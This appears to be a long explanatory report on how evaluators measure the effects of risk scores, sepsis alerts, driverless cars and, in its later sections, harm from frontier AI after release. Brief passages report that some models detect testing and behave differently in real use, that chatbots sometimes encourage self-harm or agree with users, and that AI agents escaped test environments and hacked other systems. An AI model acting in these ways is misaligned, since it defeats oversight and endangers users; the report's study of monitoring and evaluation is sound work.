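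Several safeguards can reduce the risk of bias. Preregistration means publishing the planned outcomes, sample and analysis before seeing the results. Suppose a tool has no effect and researchers try ten independent analyses, each with a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the tool's favour. The chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful one can't make the correction.

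Estimates also change through ordinary revision. In a July 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues reported that the tool had narrowed the racial gap in removals by about 3 percentage points, or 70% of the original gap. In the 2026 version, they reported a reduction of 1.7 points, or about half of the gap. When researchers file an analysis plan in advance, readers can tell the planned analysis from later revisions, which may well be improvements.

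Shared code lets other people find errors and try different assumptions if they also have access to the data. Because child protection records are confidential, a county might have to run outsiders' code itself or let outsiders use the records in a secure room.

A separate team can also report what a tool's designers leave out, such as Allegheny County's new rules on home visits. But if that team relies on the same records, it can't recover anything the agency didn't store.

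### Open tools with unclear results

The Dane County trial was inconclusive even though the tool it tested wasn't secret. The Public Safety Assessment's weights are published, so anyone can calculate a score by hand. County officials worked closely with the researchers, and when fewer cases arrived than the expected 3,000 or more a year, they agreed to extend the trial by six months. Even with the extension, the trial was far too small to detect the effect its results suggested was likely.

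Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the tool's development, also gave the county a grant for staff to run it and took part in discussions about how to randomize cases. The trial still found no benefit, so the sponsor's interests don't explain the result either.

Even so, the researchers relied partly on a confidential document to learn about the data behind the tool, and they had no affordable way to confirm independently that commissioners received the printout in the right cases. If staff sometimes mixed up the two groups, the measured effect would be too small, and the county's records might not show the mix-ups.

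The R Street Institute observes that the policing methods with the strongest evidence are also the most transparent. One is risk terrain modeling, which identifies risky places from features such as bus stops and liquor stores. But the evaluations the institute cites tested these predictions together with interventions designed for each place, so the benefit may have come from the interventions. If it did, publishing a commercial program's formula would not make its patrols more effective.

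People with access to records can settle narrower questions. According to R Street Institute, a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions that PredPol's successor made for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. This is useful evidence against the program, although any prediction for a small area and a short period will usually miss, as those in the Philadelphia trial did. A fairer test would compare the program with another way of choosing squares, as the PredPol study did with police analysts. It would also need to record where officers went, because a correct prediction looks wrong if a patrol prevents the crime.

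## Evaluations that reached an answer, and why

In a trial in a large Colorado county, a random draw decided which families' risk scores staff could see, and researchers measured outcomes with hospital records instead of records from the agency that used the tool. Most evaluators of risk tools lack these two advantages. The trial is among the best evidence that a risk tool can make children safer, although its main result is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

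### Child injuries in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about six social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the study randomized whether a team could look up a household's scores, which rated each child's risk of removal from home within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. For the other households, the same screen showed no score. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

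The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The researchers linked the children to records from hospitals across the state, and counted visits starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

| Outcome | Score not available | Effect of making it available | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | −0.071 to +0.003 |
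| All hospital visits, per child | 1.59 | −0.02 | −0.40 to +0.35 |
| Children investigated | about 30% | +0.1 points | −4.0 to +4.2 points |
| Children placed in foster care | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −1.2 to +1.7 points |

Children whose scores were available had 34 fewer hospital visits for injuries per 1,000 children, or about 90 fewer in total. Grimon and Mills give a 90% interval of 3 to 65 fewer visits per 1,000, which excludes zero, but the usual 95% interval just includes it.

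The researchers chose their hospital measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Their preferred harm index gives equal weight to six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, which means a tool with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. Other reasonable ways of counting the visits gave p-values from 0.027 to 0.100.

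Making the score available reduced a child's chance of being in the top 1% of the harm index by 60% (p = 0.004). But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the group contains only about 47 children. Their estimate that the tool saved $1.25 million in public spending, compared with a cost of about $280,000 over two years, depends on the same few children.

### How the estimate changed

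In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries. This matches their result for the 3,431 children with more than a few months of hospital records after their first report. Injury visits in that group fell by 0.060 per child, from 0.210. The February 2026 version reports a 21% fall. It uses all 4,681 children because the researchers had not specified the narrower sample in advance.

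The smaller estimate may partly reflect short follow-up, since a child first reported near the end of the trial had little time to be injured. The two 95% intervals also overlap heavily, from 51% to 6% fewer visits in the earlier analysis and from 43% fewer to 2% more in the later one. Even so, the result is clearly significant in one reasonable sample and borderline in another, so the evidence is weaker than it seemed from the 29% figure.

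A finding about decisions changed more. An early version reported that workers who had the score became less likely to investigate families with high scores. This pattern disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow team that did not use the tool.

The randomization also had mistakes. A coding error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. The attempted repair gave the tool to any sibling group with mixed assignments. Three siblings with no recorded mother therefore stayed in the comparison group only if chance put all three there, a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/2. The researchers could correct for this because they knew the rule. Another 80 children moved from the comparison group to the tool group during the trial. Under the extreme assumption that none of them had any relevant hospital visits, the p-value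 for the harm index rises to 0.101.

### How the score might have helped

Teams with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they cannot have prevented injuries simply by following the score. They seem to have chosen different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm when the team had the score.

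Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support, since teams mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events slightly more often when the score was available. But the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to check the family's history.

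The size of the effect is harder to explain. Suppose the tool led teams to investigate one child in ten whom they would otherwise have passed over, and to drop an equal number of other investigations. Each added investigation would then have to prevent about 0.34 injury visits to produce the overall fall, even if the dropped investigations led to no harm. That is twice the average number of visits per child without the tool. It is possible, because a few children account for many visits and teams often had several chances to act, as the average child appeared in about two reports. But it is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than 21%.

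The racial findings are even less certain. Only 170 children in the sample were recorded as Black. Without the tool, the county investigated them much more often than other children. The tool narrowed this gap by an estimated 13 percentage points, but the interval ran from a 34-point narrowing to an 8-point widening. The reduction was statistically significant only among children with low scores.

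### Two similar trials

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial of a similar child protection tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. COVID-19 and the trial's design left it with too little statistical power to show whether the tool helped. Grimon and Mills explain that it randomized teams by day, so a family reported again on another day got a new random assignment. Suppose a family starts in the comparison group and somebody reports it twice more. The chance that a team sees its score at least once is

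1 − 0.5² = 0.75

After a year, most such families would no longer show what happens without the tool. This matters little for a study of a single decision, but it makes the tool's effect on later injuries very hard to measure.

Recordings from Douglas County also suggest that the score had limited influence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of staff discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) and found that staff disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Other researchers will find this hard to check because the team, which has published its code, is not allowed to share the transcripts and must eventually destroy them.

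*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial that did find a change in decisions. The trial randomized supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later referrals for maltreatment when supervisors had the score. There was no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

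This supports the general claim that risk scores can help child protection agencies, but the two positive trials differ on the specifics. The Northampton supervisors acted more often on high scores, but the Colorado teams did not, and new reports in Colorado did not fall significantly. New referrals are also a less independent outcome than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report, so referrals can fall for reasons other than better treatment. Services can also raise referrals by bringing a family into contact with more people who must report maltreatment.

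### Sepsis alerts, with and without random assignment

Most research on sepsis software does not test whether it benefits patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight studies of continuously updating models. The evidence is mainly retrospective, so the models' effect on patients remains uncertain.

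The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in JAMA in 2025, measured deaths among 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. It tested a simple alert based on low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which each ward started showing alerts to staff at a randomly assigned time. Until then, the software ran silently.

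After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower on wards with visible alerts (interval 7% to 23%). If 3% of patients would otherwise have died, that would mean four or five fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients on those wards were also 30% more likely to have a lactate test and about twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered in the 12 hours after an alert.

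The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic began partway through. Because some wards had visible alerts while others did not in the same months, the researchers could adjust for changes over time. This adjustment matters a great deal because more wards had alerts in the later months. Some error would remain if the pandemic affected wards that got alerts early differently from those that got them late.

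Counting deaths among all patients was also important. The software issued alerts for 14.6% of patients on wards where staff could see the alerts and 17.6% on wards where they could not. The tool itself may have affected which patients had alerts, for example if early treatment prevented a later alert, so comparing only those patients could have meant comparing different kinds of patients.

A study of another system, TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), found a similar difference in deaths but is much weaker evidence about the alert, because nobody randomized how quickly clinicians responded. According to Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians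 confirmed the alert within three hours (interval 1.7 to 5.1).

Such a difference could easily arise without any benefit. Suppose half the patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Suppose also that clinicians quickly confirm two-thirds of the obvious cases and one-third of the confusing ones.

| | Confirmed quickly | Confirmed late or never |
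|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 67% | 33% |
| Confusing cases | 33% | 67% |
| Deaths | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Death rates differ by 3.3 percentage points even though responding faster made no difference to any patient. The adjustment in the TREWS study would remove this bias if the records showed how confusing each case was, but doctors often don't record their first impressions. All the patients in the comparison also had alerts, so even with a perfect adjustment, the study would measure the benefit of responding quickly to an alert, which may differ from the benefit of installing the software.

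### Driverless cars and human drivers

The comparison for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is not randomized, but the difference is very large. Waymo's software drives the car, so its effect does not depend on whether a person follows its advice. The company also knows how far its cars have travelled, so evaluators can calculate crashes per million miles.

In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo must report its crashes to federal regulators, while the human figures come mainly from police reports.

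One objection to the human benchmark is that police never hear about many minor crashes. US regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so researchers often raise the human rate to compensate. Suppose police record 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and driverless cars have 0.8. The raw reduction is 60%. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 raises it to 2.9 and the reduction to 73%. The correction changes the size of the benefit, but the cars would look safer than human drivers even without it.

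The comparison also depends on which roads and drivers are included in the human crash rate. Taxis spend much of their time on busy city streets, where crashes are more common than on an average mile, so a citywide human rate can make Waymo's cars look worse than they are. But that rate also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. It would be harder for Waymo to outperform sober drivers in new cars, though that comparison would be less useful for estimating what happens when a taxi replaces an ordinary trip.

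Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have about 26. If that benchmark is right, chance variation in a count of two gives an interval of 72% to 99% fewer claims. The benchmark would have to be about 13 times too high for the cars to be no safer than people by this measure. Waymo's involvement in both studies is a reason to check the methods, but an error that large would be easy to notice.

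American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over 56.7 million miles. Even having no deaths over that distance would be very weak evidence that the cars prevent them.

### What the successful studies share

Four features recur in these evaluations: the comparison was chosen before launch, people other than the tool's users recorded the outcomes, researchers knew which cases were exposed to the tool, and there were enough events to detect a plausible effect. The table includes some of the less conclusive studies to test this pattern.

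| Study | Comparison fixed before launch | Outcome independent of the tool's users | Exposure known | Enough events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado child protection | Yes, with errors | Yes | Mostly | Barely |
| SCREEN | Yes | Partly, but deaths are hard to misrecord | Yes | Yes |
| TREWS | No | Partly, but deaths are hard to misrecord | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo | No | Partly | Yes | For injuries, not deaths |
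| Dane County bail | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Philadelphia patrols | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Chicago list | No | For deaths, not arrests | No | No |
| Allegheny County, first version | No | No | Mostly | Yes |

The first three features are not enough. The Dane County trial had them, but it had far too few cases to detect the likely effect. The comparison areas in Philadelphia had only 68 property crimes. The Colorado comparison group had about 350 injury visits, and even that was barely enough to suggest a 21% reduction.

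A large sample does not make up for an unsound comparison. Allegheny County had data on tens of thousands of children, but evaluators could not separate the tool's effect from that of the new home visit rules. The TREWS study included enough deaths to estimate the difference in mortality precisely, but the alert may not have caused that difference.

Random assignment matters less when the effect is very large. A modest difference between the groups of patients could explain the 19% relative reduction in deaths in the TREWS study, but only an enormous error in the benchmark could explain a 92% reduction in injury claims. Few tools that only advise people can have effects that large, so their evaluators almost always need a comparison fixed in advance.

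Outcome data collected independently of a tool's users are most useful when the tool can change what those users record. In the Colorado study, investigators found more injuries when teams had the score, so relying on their findings would have linked the tool to more harm. The hospital records showed less harm when teams had the score. In SCREEN, the hospitals that used the alerts also recorded the deaths, but an alert is unlikely to change whether staff record a death.

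A weakness of the list is that it comes from a handful of studies chosen because they seemed to reach an answer. A trial can also have all four features and find no benefit, as the American trial of vaccine prompts did.

The more conclusive studies still leave practical questions open. SCREEN does not show whether a complex model would save more lives than its three-part rule, or whether the alerts would help in hospitals that already respond quickly to sepsis. Waymo's results cover the software and streets in use during the study, and both change as the company expands. In Colorado, the county made the tool available for every family after the trial, so researchers can no longer compare the two groups to learn whether the reduction in injuries lasts.

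## Counting harm from frontier AI after release

In the Colorado trial, researchers knew which decision the score was meant to inform, and they learned from hospital records which children later came to harm. Evaluators of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have no single decision to study and no fixed outcome to measure. The same model may plan a holiday for one person, fix software for another, and write messages for a third who is trying to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. Much of the harm also happens off the platform.

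| Harm | What the AI company may see | Where the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Requests for scripts, translations or fake photographs | Bank records and complaints to the police |
| Cyberattacks | Requests for code, or commands that an AI agent runs | The victim's computer logs and insurance claims |
| Self-harm by vulnerable users | The conversation | Hospital and death records |

The company that has the conversation usually doesn't know the outcome, and whoever records the outcome usually doesn't know whether AI played a part.

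Almost all the available data concern AI's involvement in harm, and even a complete record of involvement would not show AI's effect. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 successful scams, and 900 of those would have succeeded with human-written messages. AI then caused only 100 of the scams. The net effect could be smaller still, or even a reduction, if banks use AI to stop other scams.

### Fraud

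Americans reported losing about $20.9 billion to online scams and other cybercrime in 2025, according to Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) figures in TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026). *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026* (Stone, 2026) lists 22,364 complaints involving AI that year, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to have a section on AI, so these figures don't show a trend.

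These counts also depend on victims noticing the AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines investment scams that use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or voices. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. But about 62,000 concerned "pig butchering", a cryptocurrency scam in which the criminal first wins the victim's trust. The FBI associates this scam with AI-generated media. AI's share of the complaints could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 85%, or more.

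Complaints of investment fraud rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, from 48,000. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. If that share had risen from 4.8% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025, complaints would have risen by half with no increase in the number of victims.

The total amount of fraud is just as uncertain. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives reported scam losses of $15.9 billion and estimates of the true annual total above $500 billion. TechSpot's figure for online fraud is $150 billion. Even if AI had increased all fraud by a tenth, the increase would be much smaller than the difference between these estimates.

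Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more or less dangerous per attempt. Nobody counts the attempts, because most people who ignore a fake advertisement don't report it.

### Cyberattacks

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, using cases from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and others. Mengesha and colleagues used it to look for a trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.

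| Confirmed data breaches | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 12,195 | More than 22,000 |
| Finance and insurance | 927 | 1,300 |
| Finance and insurance, firms known to have 1,000 or more staff | 117 | 50 |

Breaches rose by 40% in the sector but fell by 57% among firms known to be large. Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on the fall. The organisations that contribute cases change from year to year, and Verizon's data don't give the size of the firm for about 70% of the sector's breaches. The data also omit most failed attacks. In the second period, 96% of the recorded incidents at large firms were breaches, probably because firms deal with unsuccessful attacks internally.

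No source separates these breaches by whether attackers used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assume that almost every sophisticated attack on the sector now involves some AI. That assumption removes the need to count AI-enabled attacks separately, but it leaves almost no current sophisticated attacks without AI for comparison.

Verizon's 2026 report includes data on 793 attackers whom Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, caught breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker asked for help with about 15 techniques. Overall, Verizon judges that attackers mainly use AI to automate and scale up methods they already know. The data cover what people asked Claude to do, so they are weak evidence of how many break-ins succeeded or how many attackers Anthropic missed.

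Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further in some cases by trying to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common misuse is. Only one case, an illicit attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards could explain this, but so could limited access to those models or undetected misuse.

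More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025. It finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, but leaves open whether AI has increased the overall number or severity of attacks. Recorded attacks could be rising because AI helps attackers or because defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

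### Vulnerable users

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so this would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. The figure measures how many people in distress use the chatbot. Many would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them.

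Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly in the United States. They multiplied the estimated number of American users of all the main chatbots by 0.15% a week, then by the rate of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests of its own models. That rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
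|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. The average conversation had become safer, but someone who counted only the bad responses would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

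The annual totals also don't show that the trend reversed during 2025. If the number of users grew evenly through the year, the same assumptions imply about 640,000 bad responses in July and 130,000 in December. The drop came in August and October, when the assumed rate of bad responses fell.

These estimates are fragile. The 0.15% figure comes from one company at one time, but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every company and both years. OpenAI's tests used conversations it described as challenging, so the rates of bad responses in ordinary use may be much lower. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and often designed to agree with the user, could be worse than ChatGPT. After allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while risk per conversation fell.

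Counting bad responses also does not measure injuries, because some people would have ignored a bad response, while others may have come to harm after one that looked acceptable. Only records from outside the company, such as hospital admissions, could distinguish these cases.

### When better detection looks like more misuse

AI companies try to stop the misuse they record, which distorts their records much as a sepsis alert changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for attempted fraud one year and 2,000 the next.

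| | First year | Second year, if attempts doubled | Second year, if detection doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share detected | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Accounts banned | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts missed | 9,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 |

The number of bans is the number of attempts multiplied by the share detected, and the company knows only the number of bans. Undetected fraud could have doubled or fallen by a ninth without changing the published count.

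Real counts can change much faster. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025 update) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026 update). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

Part of the rise in 2025 may come from a change in what the company counts. In August 2025, it linked these bans only to its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. That change can't explain the much larger jump in 2026, because the listed grounds stayed the same. More users, better detection or more fake accounts could each have contributed, so the jump is poor evidence that harmful use rose eightfold.

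Catching accounts sooner can also increase the number of bans. Suppose 1,000 criminals each open a new account as soon as they lose the old one. If the company takes four weeks to catch each account, it bans about 13,000 a year. If it takes only one week, it bans about 52,000, although there are still 1,000 criminals and each account does less damage.

A fall in detected misuse is just as ambiguous. A criminal whose requests Claude refuses may give up or switch to another company's model. They may also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it without any company monitoring it. In each case, the misuse disappears from Anthropic's records.

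A company could estimate what it misses by checking a random sample of the accounts it has not flagged. Suppose the company in the table has 10 million unflagged accounts in the first year, and reviewers find fraud in nine of a random 10,000. This implies about 9,000 missed accounts, with an interval from about 4,000 to 17,000. Repeating the check the next year would help show whether attempts or detection had doubled. But the method works only if reviewers can recognise fraud, and a request for a polite email from a bank looks the same whether a bank employee or a thief makes it. The reviewers would also have to read private conversations, almost all of them innocent.

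### Incident databases and their missing denominators

Outsiders mostly rely on public lists of incidents. In 2026, the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news articles, contained 1,460 incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, uses AI to sort news stories and contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to one. The number of entries depends on three things:

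recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe the last term as a series of filters. People have to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, make a record of it and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and accept that it fits the definition. If each of these six filters lets through half of the cases that reach it, the database contains 1.6% of the harms. If each lets through 60%, it contains 4.7%, so the count triples without any change in the amount of harm.

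Their search for cases of chatbots and self-harm shows how badly this can distort a trend. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, covering two people, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase came from two broad entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users, so recorded harm jumped because the company chose to publish a figure. The OECD monitor had 77 matching American entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

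Some companies and harms are also more visible than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses incidents involving companies registered with the US securities regulator. This excludes OpenAI, but the paper notes that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's owner. Without usage figures, that count can't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous, because widely used products from famous companies also attract more reporters. The paper warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

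Slow harms are especially likely to go uncounted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event. All its accounts come from journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies, and none from a child. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue more broadly that workplace staff may gradually stop checking an AI system that is usually right. If they do, the people who would have reported its errors no longer notice them. The paper doesn't estimate how often this happens.

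Dividing incidents by usage helps only if reporting stays constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines several sources into an index and finds that incidents have fallen relative to usage. It argues that growing public attention and better detection inflate the incident count, so the true fall is probably larger. But it acknowledges that journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine. Reported incidents would then fall relative to usage even if the risk stayed the same.

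Harm from driverless cars is easier to count well because crashes can be compared with miles driven. In the United States, mandatory crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' total mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The second mileage figure relies on a guess about Waymo's share of the industry, but the rate falls at either end of the range they considered. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a mile, since one conversation may be a request for a recipe and another may last for months.

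Surveys can avoid some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that somebody had made fake or other non-consensual intimate images of them. This figure has a denominator and doesn't depend on news coverage, but it still doesn't count victims who don't know such images exist.

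### What a count of zero can show

The most serious harms may not have happened yet, but a count of zero still leaves room for some risk. Suppose a harm has probability p in each use, and evaluators observe n independent uses without a single case. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a million uses with no harm leave an upper bound of about three cases per million uses. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 300 cases a day. For driverless cars, 56.7 million miles without a death would leave an upper bound of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the rate for American drivers.

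The rule assumes that evaluators would see every case. If they would see only a share s, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(sn)

If 10% of harmful cases are detected and a million uses produce no known cases, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million. If the detection rate is unknown, so is this bound, and if nobody would have noticed the harm, a count of zero is worthless as evidence. The bound also holds only if the uses are independent. A thousand conversations with one harmless user are much weaker evidence than one conversation with each of a thousand people.

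For a harm such as a catastrophic cyberattack, months may be a better unit than conversations. After two years without an attack, the upper bound on the risk is still about 12% a month. Even that bound assumes the risk stayed constant, but developers release more capable models every few months, and criminals learn to use them.

Counting near misses can provide information sooner than counting harms. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability of a failure from the probability that a failure causes harm. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, and one error in 1,000 gets past every other check and hurts somebody. The harm then occurs once in 10 million uses, and evaluators would need 30 million uses without a case to show that the rate is no higher than that. The errors would appear about ten times in 100,000 uses. Evaluators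 would still need separate evidence on how often errors lead to harm, as well as logs of errors that somebody caught in time. Aviation has a mature system for reporting such errors confidentially, while practices in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised.

### What AI monitoring covers

Companies that deploy AI have trouble monitoring even their own systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues examined the problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). The study draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025.

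Participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One said that many organisations don't check whether people break their terms of service, for example by adapting a model to produce images of child sexual abuse. Companies often don't know whether their users are children, doctors or elderly people, which affects how much damage a bad answer can do. Developers of open-weight models can't follow what happens to a model after release or take it back.

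Rao and colleagues also point to harms that incident reports handle badly, such as a harm that affects thousands of people but is too small to observe in any one of them. Technical measurements may also be unreliable, because some models can detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently in real use.

The study catalogues what practitioners and researchers said, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is. The workshops also took place before AI companies gave outside evaluators the access they announced in late 2026. A more lasting limitation is that the study defines monitoring as covering an AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not wider social indicators. A company could therefore solve every problem in the catalogue and still not know whether its model had increased fraud.

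The *International AI Safety Report* finds that AI-generated content has clearly caused serious harm in individual cases, but that there is little systematic evidence on how often such harm occurs or how severe it is. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than studies of whole populations, and victims of fraud or abuse may stay silent out of embarrassment or fear.

### Who can see the records

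*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have reported or volunteered, while AI developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. The law gives outsiders a small part of that data. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no rule requires officials to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few frontier developers and the most severe events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model, so an ordinary scam would not appear in either state's reports. Neither law requires public disclosure.

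Another European law, the Digital Services Act, does require companies to publish figures. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the company's detection systems and its action against illegal or forbidden content in services subject to the law. These figures record enforcement, so they are ambiguous in the same way as the number of banned accounts.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR is well placed to examine Anthropic's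 models and practices, possibly including how much misuse Anthropic's detectors miss. But Anthropic doesn't know how much money a scam victim lost, so METR can't learn that from the company.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These assessments also concern models and company practice. An agreed scope could include records of misuse, but OpenAI knows no more than Anthropic about what happens to victims afterwards.

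The redactions could make harm much harder to measure, because a company may consider the number of its users or conversations confidential. If an evaluator reports 500 dangerous responses but has to remove the number of conversations, readers can't calculate a rate. After a delay of a few months, the findings may concern a model that few people still use.

European officials have stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Evaluations examine the model, but reports of serious incidents give officials some information about effects in the world. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed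 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. Even if the Commission wins that argument, it would learn about particular incidents, not how often AI causes harm.

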